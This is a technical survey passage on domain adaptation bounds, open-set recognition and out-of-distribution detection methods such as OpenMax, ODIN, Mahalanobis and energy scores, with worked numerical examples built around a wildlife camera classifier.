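Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that the problem can stay hard under much more favourable assumptions. They assumed that covariate shift holds and that every target input is at least half as common in the source as in the target, so no importance weight exceeds 2. They also assumed that the learner knows a very simple set of classifiers, with VC dimension 1, that contains a perfect one for the target.

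The slides of a talk by Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, state the result exactly. Let N be the number of possible inputs, s the number of labelled source examples and t the number of unlabelled target inputs. For some such set of classifiers, no algorithm can keep its error below ε with probability 1 − δ on every problem of this kind if

s + t < √[(1 − 2(ε + δ)) N].

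There are 2^64 possible black-and-white images of 8 by 8 pixels. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the requirement is about 3.3 billion examples.

None of the weights in these problems is larger than 2, so Cortes and colleagues' bound would make the problems easy for a learner that knew the weights, but the weights are hard to find. The square root also appears in the birthday problem, where two random samples from N possibilities rarely share a member until their sizes approach √N. With smaller samples, the learner hardly ever sees the same input in both, so it rarely gets direct evidence about any input's weight.

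Most of the examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are often easy to collect. Ben-David and Urner show that, in some settings, with enough of these inputs, a learner needs only as many labelled source examples as it would for an ordinary learning problem.

Similar images tend to have the same label, which the theorem does not assume. Ben-David's slides present a guarantee for problems where class boundaries run through sparsely populated regions. The algorithm gives each target input the label of its nearest neighbour in the source data. The part of the error bound that depends on sample size shrinks like m^(−1/(k+1)) for m source examples with k features. With 20 features, halving that part takes about 2.1 million times as much source data.

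### Domain-adversarial training

The bound suggested training neural networks to learn features that keep the source error low and also make the two domains hard to tell apart. The 2006 paper proposed looking for such features as a promising direction, and Ganin and colleagues put the idea into practice in 2016 with their domain-adversarial neural network.

The system has three parts. A feature network turns each input into a list of numbers. From those numbers, a label network predicts the class, and a discriminator predicts whether the input came from the source or the target. Training adjusts the label network to reduce its errors on labelled source examples, and the discriminator to reduce its own errors. It adjusts the feature network to reduce the label network's errors and increase the discriminator's. Developers can train all three parts in one pass by reversing the sign of the discriminator's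 gradient, the values used to update the parameters, before it reaches the feature network.

If a good discriminator does no better than chance at telling the domains apart, the features have nearly the same distribution in both, and the estimated divergence is close to zero. The first two terms of the bound are then small. But λ is now the lowest combined error on the two domains that any classifier using the new features can achieve, and training can make it larger.

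Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed the most extreme case possible of this. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are labeled 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are labeled 1 below 1½. A classifier that labels inputs 1 only between −½ and 1½ is right about every input in both domains, so λ is 0.

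If the feature network adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input, both domains become evenly spread between 0 and 1, and no discriminator can do better than guessing. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half of that range in the source and the lower half in the target. Any classifier that uses this feature therefore labels each value correctly in one domain and incorrectly in the other, so a source error of 0 means a target error of 1.

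The bound still holds because λ has risen from 0 to 1. Before the transformation, the domains were completely separate, so half the divergence was 1 and the bound was also 1. Training has moved the whole amount from a term developers can measure to one they can't. At the reserve, the equivalent would be a feature network that matches woodland deer with visitors' foxes and woodland foxes with visitors' deer. The discriminator could not detect the swap.

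### Different class proportions

Zhao and colleagues also prove that aligned features must cause errors whenever the proportions of the classes differ. Suppose deer appear in half of the visitors' photographs and in 90% of the woodland ones. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier labels the same share of photographs "deer" in each. Its error rate in each domain is at least the gap between that share and the true share of deer, so the source and target errors add up to at least 40 percentage points. If the source error is near zero, the target error must be at least nearly 40%. Zhao and colleagues' general formula gives a weaker minimum of about 7 points for these numbers, and they say it may not be the tightest possible.

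They tested domain-adversarial training on the handwritten digits of MNIST and USPS and on SVHN's photographs of house numbers. The proportions of the digits differ between the collections. In all four transfers, target accuracy rose quickly during the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. This fits the theory but doesn't show that the differing class proportions caused the decline. The decline is also a practical problem, because developers without target labels can't tell when target accuracy has peaked.

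The same paper proposes another bound, which replaces λ with the average difference between the true labelling rules of the two domains. This difference is zero under covariate shift. If the bound held for any set H, the target error in the odd-and-even example would be at most 1/6, but it is at least 5/6. H must also contain the true labelling rules, because the lemma behind the bound covers only pairs of classifiers in H. Adding the rule "odd points 0, even points 1" to the threshold classifiers raises half the divergence from 1/6 to 1, which removes the contradiction. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) notes that such a difference between labelling rules is not well defined where the supports of the two domains don't match.

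### Are real domains easier?

Photographs are unlikely to have labels that alternate like those of the odd and even points. The 2006 paper acknowledged that one can construct cases with a large λ, but argued that "such examples do not occur for realistic domain adaptation problems" if H is rich enough, because a labelling rule that is simple in one domain is usually about as simple in the other. The results on Amazon reviews support this argument, but those on digits are less encouraging. Zhao and colleagues mention an earlier report that domain-adversarial training fails to transfer from MNIST to SVHN, even though both datasets show the same ten digits.

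Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, argue that worst-case analysis gives too much weight to hard but rare problems. They instead treat each problem (a source, a target and a labelling rule) as a draw from a known distribution. The best learner gives each target input the label that is most probable given the data, and its average error depends on how uncertain the target labels remain.

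In the odd-and-even example, suppose the even points have the same label as the odd ones in 99% of problems and the opposite label in the rest. The best learner copies the neighbouring label. Its average error is 1%, but it is wrong about every target point in the 1% of problems where the labels are opposite. If the two labellings are equally common, no learner can achieve an average error below 50%. A task that is impossible in the worst case can therefore be easy on average, but only for a learner that knows how common each kind of problem is. Dong and colleagues offer a theoretical argument and do not measure how often real domains are of the easy kind. For a novel shift, the frequencies they assume are what developers would be least likely to know.

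Even without λ, the bound is usually too loose to predict an error rate. *ODD* (2025), a paper on estimating a model's performance after a shift, describes such bounds as worst-case and often loose. Other researchers try to predict the target error directly from unlabelled target inputs. Their predictions may be accurate on familiar kinds of shift, but the argument from two labellings applies to them too. The unweighted classifier in the paired tasks has an error of 100% in one and 0% in the other. With alternating points, the available data are identical in both tasks, so any estimate made from them is wrong by at least 50 percentage points in one of the tasks.

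Part of the looseness is avoidable. If there is no shift and the best classifier in H is wrong on 5% of inputs, λ is 10%, because it counts that error once for each domain. The bound for the same classifier is then 15%. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, shows how to remove the source-error term by changing the training objective. The learner looks for a classifier whose disagreement with each member of H, measured on source inputs, is at most slightly larger than that member's own source error. Applying this condition to h* gives

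target error ≤ λ + a divergence term + a small margin,

which is about 10% in the example. λ is still there, and Stavropoulos repeats that it is unavoidable in the worst case and that developers generally cannot estimate it without target labels.

### What the learner sees of the target

In the standard set-up of this theory, the learner receives labelled source data and a sample of unlabelled target inputs. Some algorithms, such as the nearest-neighbour method, ignore the target sample. However, the nearest-neighbour guarantee assumes that the source covers every region where target inputs occur, and checking this requires knowledge of the target.

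Recent versions let the learner reject a task. In testable learning with distribution shift, the framework that Stavropoulos extends, an algorithm examines the target sample and either outputs a classifier or rejects. It must accept, with high probability, when source and target inputs have the same distribution. When it accepts, the standard guarantee on its error still includes λ. The algorithm accepts or rejects a whole sample, whereas an out-of-distribution detector has to judge inputs one at a time. Whether such detectors can be learned is a separate question.

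The theory also assumes a fixed set of labels. If 5% of the woodland photographs show species outside the classifier's list, any classifier limited to that list mislabels all of them, so λ is at least 0.05. The unlabelled sample may contain these photographs, but it does not indicate that their correct labels are missing from the list.

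## 2013–2024: Classifiers that must recognise unknown classes

Open-set recognition adds the answer "unknown" to a classifier's fixed list of labels. The reserve's classifier would still have to name red deer, sika, foxes and badgers correctly, but would also have to label a raccoon dog "unknown" even though its training data contained none.

### Earlier ways to reject an input

The reject option, which C. K. Chow analysed in 1970, lets a classifier abstain when its prediction is too uncertain. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error and d for abstaining. If the most probable class has probability p, the expected penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the classifier should abstain whenever p is below 1 − d. With d = 0.1, it answers only when p is at least 0.9.

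This rule is optimal if the probabilities are correct, but the classifier divides the total probability among the known classes only. A blurred deer that could be either species gets 50% for each, so the classifier abstains. A raccoon dog might get 97% for "badger", because the four probabilities must add up to 1 and the animal looks even less like a deer or a fox. In *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2021) therefore treats rejection as a closed-world topic and the detection of new classes as an open-world one. In *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult et al. make the same distinction, writing that "uncertain is not unknown". They also argue that adding a "background" class for uninteresting inputs is not enough.

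One-class methods learn what a single class looks like without comparing it with others. The one-class support vector machine of Schölkopf and colleagues maps examples of, say, badgers to long lists of features, as kernel mean matching does, then finds a plane that separates most of them from the origin by as wide a margin as possible. With a Gaussian kernel, inputs far from the data have almost no similarity to any training example, so the accepted region is finite. Its size depends heavily on the kernel's width. If the kernel is too narrow, the method accepts little besides the training examples.

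### Open space risk

In 2013, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave the problem a formal definition. Let f(x) be 1 if the classifier recognises x as a member of some class, such as badgers, and 0 otherwise. Let O be the part of the accepted space that lies far from any known example, and let S be a large ball containing both O and the badger training examples. The open space risk is

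R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

the share of the accepted volume that lies far from the data. Open-set recognition then means finding the f that minimises R_O(f) plus a constant times the error on the training examples.

An ordinary linear classifier does badly by this measure. It computes a weighted sum of the features and accepts everything on one side of a plane. The score keeps growing with distance from the plane, so the accepted region has no outer limit, and the highest scores can belong to inputs unlike any training photograph. Draw a ball of radius r around the training data and a larger ball of radius R with the same centre. If the plane passes through the centre, the classifier accepts half of each ball, and the risk is

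1 − (r/R)^d

for d features. With 20 features and R only twice r, about one millionth of the accepted volume lies in the inner ball.

Scheirer and colleagues' remedy, the 1-vs-set machine, adds a second plane parallel to the first and accepts only inputs in the slab between them. They give the slab's risk as zero in this model because its share of the outer ball's volume shrinks to zero as R grows. But their formula divides by the accepted volume, not the ball's. By that formula, the slab's risk also approaches 1 in two or more dimensions, because the slab still extends without limit parallel to the planes.

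Open space risk measures volume, which is a poor guide to where unknown classes will appear. Scheirer and colleagues justify it by treating all labels as equally likely far from the training data. But a photograph of a raccoon dog may well lie close to the training photographs of badgers, where labelling it a badger adds nothing to the risk. The definition also doesn't specify which features to use or how far from the training data open space begins.

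### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) brought the idea to deep networks by measuring distance between lists of logits, the network's raw class scores. A network normally turns its logits v_1, …, v_N into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides exp(v_j) by the sum of exp(v_k) over all classes. The paper's method, OpenMax, changes the logits before this step.

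Developers prepare it after training:

1. For each class j, they take the training images that the network classifies correctly and average their logit vectors. Call the average μ_j.
2. They measure the distance from each of these images to μ_j and fit a Weibull distribution, a flexible curve with three parameters here, to the largest distances (20 in the main experiments). The fit gives a function F_j(d) that is close to 0 at distances typical of the class and approaches 1 far beyond them.

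For each new input, the system then does the following:

3. It ranks the classes by logit. For the class in place i among the top α, it multiplies the logit by w_j = 1 − [(α − i)/α] × F_j(d), where d is the input's distance from μ_j. For all other classes, w_j is 1.
4. It adds up everything it has removed, Σ v_j(1 − w_j), and makes this the logit of a new class, "unknown".
5. It applies softmax to all N + 1 logits. It rejects the input if "unknown" comes first or if the winning probability is below a threshold.

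Step 3 of the published algorithm has 1 − F_j in place of F_j, which would give the largest penalty to inputs close to the class average. The accompanying text describes the term as the Weibull's cumulative probability, which is F_j.

Suppose a raccoon dog gets logits of 6 for badger, 4 for fox and 1 for each deer. Softmax gives "badger" a probability of 87%. Let α be 4 and F_j be 0.9 for every class, because the pattern of logits is unusual for all of them. OpenMax reduces the badger logit to 1.95 and the fox logit to 2.2, and gives "unknown" a logit of 6.075, which makes its probability 95%.

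Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on a network trained on the 1,000 classes of the 2012 edition of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The test set had 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 images from about 360 categories that ImageNet's organisers had dropped after 2010, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are artificial patterns that people cannot recognise but that networks label with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It was especially good at rejecting the fooling images. Bendale and Boult write that it is unlikely to reject unknown classes that closely resemble known ones, such as another species of shark.

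OpenMax's developers also recommend choosing its settings with training images plus a sample of open-set images, so the test does not show how OpenMax would perform if they had no unknown images.

### What extreme value theory supports

The Weibull fit draws on extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under broad conditions, these values follow one of three families of curves, including the Weibull. This gives some reason to use the 20 most distant training badgers to estimate how often a real badger would lie even farther out. The estimate assumes that future badgers come from the same distribution as the training ones. If the woodland cameras photograph badgers at night, the badgers' distances may grow and cause false alarms.

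The theory does not give the probability that a distant input is unknown, because it does not model unknown inputs. That probability also depends on how common unknown animals are, which does not affect the Weibull curve. OpenMax's "unknown" probability is therefore better read as a detection score than as the probability that the animal is new.

Bendale and Boult also prove that thresholding this score limits open space risk in logit space. The proof does not establish how many unfamiliar images the network places near a class average, and an image of a raccoon dog whose logits resemble a typical badger's will be accepted as a badger.

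### Accuracy on known classes

Later methods were more elaborate. Some generated artificial images of unknown classes, while others flagged inputs that a network reconstructed poorly. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, asked whether a well-trained ordinary classifier could do as well. They trained networks by three methods on the standard small tests and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for separating known from unknown classes.

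Pooling easy and hard datasets may account for some of this correlation, since handwritten digits are easy on both measures. On ImageNet, where every network was tested on the same images, the correlation across many network designs was 0.63 for unknown classes very unlike the known ones and 0.88 for more similar ones. Within the ResNet family, it was 1.00 and 0.99 respectively.

Vaze and colleagues then improved the ordinary classifier with longer training, more varied alterations of the training images and label smoothing, which discourages complete certainty. They also used the largest logit, instead of the top probability, as the detection score. The main competing method was ARPL+CS, which learns, for each class, a point that represents everything outside that class, and also trains on generated "confusing" examples.

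| AUROC (%) | CIFAR-10: 6 known, 4 unknown classes | TinyImageNet: 20 known, 180 unknown classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, as earlier work reported it | 67.7 | 57.7 |
| With better training | 90.1 | 82.7 |
| With better training and the largest logit | 93.6 | 83.0 |
| ARPL+CS, as published | 91.0 | 78.2 |
| ARPL+CS with better training | 93.9 | 82.5 |

Across six tests, the ordinary classifier, using its largest logit to detect unknown classes, and the retrained ARPL+CS differed by only 0.03 points on average. Most of the new methods' apparent advantage had come from comparing them with a poorly trained ordinary classifier.

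The largest logit helps detect unknown classes because it reflects the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. Softmax gives the same probabilities for logits of 10, 5, 5 and 5 as for 6, 1, 1 and 1. Unfamiliar images tend to produce smaller features and therefore smaller logits.

Vaze and colleagues suggest that calibration explains the correlation. A calibrated classifier is correct on 90% of the inputs it labels with 90% confidence, and more accurate classifiers may be better calibrated. But calibration concerns inputs from the training distribution, so a classifier can be perfectly calibrated on the reserve's four species and still label every raccoon dog a badger with complete confidence.

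### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

One standard test trains a network on four classes of vehicle and then requires it to reject other things, such as bees, porcupines and babies. The network may succeed by reacting to colours and textures without learning what distinguishes the classes. Vaze and colleagues therefore built the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which grades unknown classes by how closely they resemble the known ones.

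For ImageNet, they measured the distance between categories in its category tree and picked 1,000 "easy" and 1,000 "hard" unknown classes. For 200 bird classes, they compared 312 labelled attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. They kept 100 classes as known and sorted the rest by their similarity to these. They did not start the bird classifier from a network trained on ImageNet, as is customary, because ImageNet contains classes that overlap with the bird classes.

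With the largest logit as the score, AUROC was 88.3% on easy birds and 79.3% on hard ones. On ImageNet, it was 78.7% on the easy set and 72.8% on the hard one. Detection can therefore be mediocre despite its strong correlation with accuracy, even for a classifier that names 78.8% of known ImageNet images correctly.

The benchmark also casts doubt on an older measure of difficulty. Scheirer and colleagues had defined the "openness" of a problem as

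1 − √[2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes)],

where the target classes are those the system has to identify. With 1,000 known ImageNet classes, going from 1,000 to 10,000 unknown ones raises openness from 18% to 59%. When Vaze and colleagues drew unknown classes at random and made this change, AUROC fell by only about 0.6 points, roughly a tenth of the difference between their easy and hard sets. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* describes the difficulty with similar classes as a "familiarity trap": the classifier confidently mistakes them for known ones.

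### Missing familiar features

Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis is that a detector using the largest logit works mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. A trained network has features useful for distinguishing its own classes. Each logit is a weighted sum of these features, so an object that activates few of them gets low logits for every class. A raccoon dog, for example, can get a low badger logit because it lacks a badger's stripes, even if the network has no feature for the raccoon dog's own distinctive traits.

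Dietterich and Guyer found that, in a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of these known classes activated about ten features above a set level, compared with about six for images of the other four classes. They then blurred the main object in photographs of known classes to identify the features that depended on it. Across 857 images of unknown classes, these features accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score. For the image rated most novel, they contributed 83% of the drop in the logit.

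The hypothesis led them to three predictions:

- The largest logit should beat a score based on distance from class averages over all features, because the distance includes features irrelevant to the class. On the CIFAR-10 split, AUROC was 88.3% against 59.7%.
- Hiding a known object should make it look novel. Blurring the known objects reduced AUROC from 67.1% to 54.0%, little better than guessing.
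- Training on extra classes should help by adding more informative features. With 10 known and 10 unknown classes from CIFAR-100, adding the other 80 classes to the training set raised AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%.

The results fit the hypothesis, but some also fit other explanations. A distance score can fail for other reasons, such as a poor estimate of how features vary together. The 80 extra classes came from the same collection as the unknown classes, so they may have supplied features suited to those unknown classes in particular.

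The hypothesis predicts two kinds of error at the reserve. A badger half hidden behind a tree would raise a false alarm. The detector would also miss a raccoon dog in the same frame as a badger, because the badger would supply the familiar features. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects in an image first and scoring each one separately. They also expect that an attacker could hide a new object by adding familiar features to the background. They argue for both the missed raccoon dog and the attack but did not test either.

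### Testing both kinds of method together

Research on open-set recognition and on out-of-distribution detection had developed largely separately, although each field's methods could run on the other's tests. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) tested methods from both fields on both kinds of test, and found that methods that did well on one kind generally did well on the other. For classifiers trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, scoring inputs by their largest logit gave an average AUROC of 94.4% on six outside image datasets and 90.3% on four open-set tests. Scoring them by their top probability gave slightly lower averages of 93.4% and 88.9%.

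Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to make low-confidence predictions on sample outliers, did better still, at 98.6% and 93.6%. The advantage mostly disappeared on larger tests.

| AUROC (%), largest logit as score | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure with photographs of places | Outlier exposure with YFCC15M images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, hard unknown classes | 75.1 | 75.6 | 72.6 |
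| Birds, hard unknown classes | 79.3 | 73.8 | 70.3 |
| Aircraft, hard unknown classes | 82.6 | 79.2 | 66.6 |
| Artistic versions of known ImageNet classes | 86.7 | 80.5 | 82.0 |

According to Wang and colleagues, outlier exposure had succeeded in the small experiments largely because its 300,000 sample outliers closely resembled the test outliers in the network's feature space. For the larger tests, they found no set of outliers that covered the range of possible shifts. Outlier exposure had therefore worked well on the kinds of novelty that researchers anticipated, but its near-perfect scores did not show how it would perform on other kinds.

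In the last row of the table, a sketch of a known animal is an input to flag, although a good classifier might name it correctly. Wang and colleagues propose a new measure, outlier-aware accuracy, to address this conflict. They also report that as ordinary accuracy rises, out-of-distribution detection improves on small datasets but gets worse on large ones. The correlation that Vaze and colleagues found for new classes may therefore not extend to other kinds of shift.

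### Where the unknown classes come from

Scheirer and colleagues acknowledged that the "unknown" classes in a test are ones the experimenter knows but has left out of training. *OpenOOD* (2022), a collection of benchmarks, describes the common practice of dividing one dataset's classes into known and unknown groups. For CIFAR-10, researchers train on six classes and test on all ten, then average the results over five such divisions.

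When unknown classes are held out from the same dataset as the known ones, all the images share a format, source and style, so a detector is less able to succeed by recognising that an image comes from a different collection. But every unknown image shows something that the dataset's makers thought to collect and name. CIFAR-10 can be split into six known and four unknown classes in 210 ways, and every split uses the same ten kinds of object. Such tests include infrared frames or mixed groups of animals only if the dataset already contains them.

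Researchers also know the classes that tests treat as unknown while they develop their methods. Some have used real open-set images to choose between versions of a model, and Vaze and colleagues exclude such methods from their main comparison. The usual mix of test images is also artificial. According to *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023), tests typically contain equal numbers of familiar and novel images.

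The reserve could run such a test itself by training on deer and foxes and measuring how often the classifier rejects badgers. The result would give the staff some idea of how the classifier would handle raccoon dogs, which are similar to badgers in size and build, but very little idea of how it would handle a drone or a picture taken through a cracked lens.

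## 2016–2020: Detectors built from a trained classifier

Some of the interest in detecting unfamiliar inputs came from researchers worried about accidents. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues listed robustness to distributional change as one of five practical research problems. For example, a cleaning robot's behaviour learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. They were especially concerned about models that perform badly in new conditions while remaining confident, such as speech recognisers trained on clean recordings and used on noisy ones.

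In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Dietterich distinguished "known unknowns", which a system can reason about explicitly, from "unknown unknowns", which its models leave out. For the reserve's classifier, the species of a blurred deer is a known unknown, and the existence of raccoon dogs is an unknown unknown. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues described anomaly detectors as a way to warn human operators of hazards. They wanted detectors with few false alarms as well as few misses, because operators who get too many alarms stop responding.

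Between 2016 and 2020, researchers built several detectors from ordinary trained classifiers. Most compute a score from an existing network and leave its predictions unchanged.

### Maximum softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the classifier's confidence in its top class as the detection score:

score(x) = max_k p(k | x).

This method has no settings apart from the threshold, so it needs no outlier data. It assumes only that unfamiliar inputs tend to get a lower top probability than familiar ones, so it can work even when the probabilities themselves are badly wrong. The digit classifier that labelled random noise with an average confidence of 91% still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%, because it was usually even more confident about real digits.

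With photographs of scenes as outliers, AUROC was 95% for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and 91% for one trained on CIFAR-100. Results on text varied more. AUROC was 75% for a classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics, with five other topics as outliers. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, AUROC was 80% on tweets but only 61% on weblogs, which are closer in style to newspaper articles. The tagger's average confidence on the weblogs was 93%.

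The image results may overstate how well the method works. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the in-distribution group in one place as all test images and in another as only the correctly classified ones. In-distribution images make up 49% of their CIFAR-10 test against noise but 43% of the CIFAR-100 one, although both datasets have 10,000 test images. This suggests that they left out misclassified images, which are more common for CIFAR-100. Leaving them out makes detection easier, because misclassified images, like out-of-distribution ones, tend to have a low top probability.

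*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and still describes their baseline as hard to beat. The baseline's main weakness is that it confuses uncertain inputs with unknown ones. Critics raised this objection again in 2025.

### ODIN

ODIN, the detector Liang and colleagues proposed in 2017, changes this score in two ways. It first divides every logit v_k by a temperature T before applying softmax:

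S(x; T) = max_k exp(v_k / T) / Σ_j exp(v_j / T).

The temperature can reverse the order of two inputs. Suppose the reserve's classifier gives these logits to a red deer and a raccoon dog:

| Photograph | Red deer | Sika | Fox | Badger | Score at T = 1 | Score at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red deer | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.881 | 0.2514 |
| Raccoon dog | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.948 | 0.2508 |

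At T = 1, the deer scores lower because sika is a close second. At a high temperature, the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 7.3 for the deer and 4 for the raccoon dog. Liang and colleagues found a similar pattern in real networks. A dog in CIFAR-10 also gets a high logit for "cat" but much lower ones for vehicles, whereas an outlier's remaining logits tend to be close together. They proved that the detection error approaches a constant as T grows, and in their experiments raising T above about 100 made little difference.

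ODIN also changes each pixel slightly before computing the score, in the direction that raises it:

x̃ = x + ε sign(∇ log S(x; T)).

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and ε is the size of the change. For small ε, the logarithm of the score rises by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Liang and colleagues observed that this sum tends to be larger for CIFAR-10 images than for outliers with the same score, so the change usually separates the two groups' scores. The network's training does not guarantee this pattern.

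With a DenseNet classifier trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN cut FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% on crops from TinyImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes. With CIFAR-100 as the training data and shrunken TinyImageNet photographs as outliers, FPR95 fell from 82.2% to 44.3%. The gains were smaller when the outliers resembled the training data. FPR95 fell from 57.1% to 47.2% for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on CIFAR-100 outliers, and from 81.8% to 81.4% for a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10 outliers.

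These figures depend on settings that Liang and colleagues tuned on images held out from each outlier collection. For each collection, they tried ten temperatures and 21 values of ε and kept the best pair. T = 1,000 was best for nearly all the photographs, but the best ε ranged from 0 to 0.0038. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) removed the need for outliers by choosing the ε that most increased the scores of held-out in-distribution images.

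### Mahalanobis distance

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. Let f(x) be the list of features just before the network's final layer. They calculate the average μ_c of these features for each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that records how the features vary around their class averages. The score is

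M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

which is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class.

This distance accounts for how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two features vary independently within each class, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A photograph 3 units from the badger average on the more variable feature has a squared distance of (3/2)² = 2.25. A photograph 1.5 units away on the less variable feature has a squared distance of (1.5/0.5)² = 9, so it counts as less typical.

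The method assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution and that all classes share the same covariance. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that, under this assumption, the class probabilities take exactly the form that a softmax classifier computes. But a softmax layer can be trained on features with any distribution, so using one does not imply that the features are normal. Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each image to the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as using softmax. This supports using class averages to tell classes apart, but it provides little evidence about inputs far from every average, where a detector most needs the assumption to hold.

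The full method slightly changes the pixels, as ODIN does, then calculates the score at several layers of the network and combines the results as Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x), where M_ℓ(x) is the score at layer ℓ and α_ℓ is that layer's weight. Lee and colleagues fitted the weights by training a simple classifier to separate in-distribution images from outliers, using a validation set of 1,000 images from each pair of collections. The layers that best distinguish those particular outliers therefore get more weight.

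Much of the method's performance came from its additions to the basic distance score. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN's house numbers as outliers, scoring inputs by their top probability gave an FPR95 of 67.5%, and ODIN gave 13.5%. The distance at the last layer alone gave 45.5%. Changing the pixels as well lowered this to 7.7%, and the full method lowered it to 3.6%.

### The energy score

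Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For three classes, logits of (5, 1, 0) and (15, 11, 10) both give a top probability of

1 / (1 + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁵) = 0.976.

Dividing the logits by a temperature would not help, because the differences between them would still be the same in both sets. But the logarithm of the summed exponentials is 5.02 for the first set and 15.02 for the second.

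Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, used this quantity as a detection score. They define the energy of an input as

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(v_k)

and use −E(x) as the score, so familiar inputs should have low energy. With K classes, the score always lies between the largest logit and that logit plus log K. It is therefore a close relative of the largest-logit score that Vaze and colleagues later used for open-set recognition.

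The logarithm of the top probability equals the largest logit minus the energy score. The largest logit and the energy score both tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the difference between familiar inputs and outliers. One CIFAR-10 classifier gave a CIFAR-10 image and an image of a house number similar top probabilities, 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

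Liu and colleagues also include a temperature in the formula, but they found that raising it made detection worse, so they fix it at 1. The only setting left to tune is the threshold, which they choose using in-distribution data.

They also argue that energy reflects the probability density of the inputs. But detectors that flag low-density inputs can fail badly when they use a model trained to estimate density. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* reports that PixelCNN++, trained on CIFAR-10, usually assigned a higher density to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC was 15.8%, far worse than guessing.

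*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) sets out how energy could take the place of density. Suppose the joint density of an input and its label y is p(x, y) = exp(v_y) / Z, where Z is a constant. Adding this up over the labels gives

log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z,

so ranking inputs by energy would rank them by density.

Ordinary training doesn't ensure that energy tracks the density of the training data. The classification loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which stay the same if a network adds 10 to every logit for an image, but the image's energy changes by 10. Two networks can therefore have the same training loss and the same predictions but rank images differently by energy. Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy of in-distribution data by raising the correct logit, which makes low energy likely for familiar inputs. They call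 energy and density "provably aligned", but training this way doesn't make energy a measure of density.

### Training on sample outliers

Outlier exposure takes a classifier and trains it further on its usual data together with an auxiliary collection of outliers. For K classes, the training objective is to minimise

average of −log p(y | x) over labelled ID examples + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ_k log p(k | x′) over outliers x′.

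The added term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. With four classes, the term is 1.39 for an even split and 3.46 when one class gets 97% and the others get 1% each. After training, the detector can use the top probability as before.

Classifiers of CIFAR images and house numbers used outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection of small web images. Classifiers of larger photographs used a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, and text classifiers used Wikipedia. The researchers removed images that also appeared in CIFAR, and set λ using validation outliers rather than tuning it separately for each test collection. Average AUROC over the test outliers rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. For a classifier of film reviews, it rose from 61.6% to 89.3%.

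Liu and colleagues applied the same idea to energy. Their extra term is

average of max(0, E(x) − m_in)² over ID examples + average of max(0, m_out − E(x′))² over outliers.

The loss penalises ordinary images with energy above m_in and outliers with energy below m_out, so m_out should be larger. The printed ranges make m_in larger. Both groups could then have the same energy without penalty, so the labels on the two ranges are probably swapped.

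Liu and colleagues compared these methods on one network design, averaging over six outlier datasets of textures, house numbers and scenes. The last column of the table lists the outlier data used in each method's original test.

| Method | CIFAR-10: FPR95 / AUROC (%) | CIFAR-100: FPR95 / AUROC (%) | Outlier data |
|---|---|---|---|
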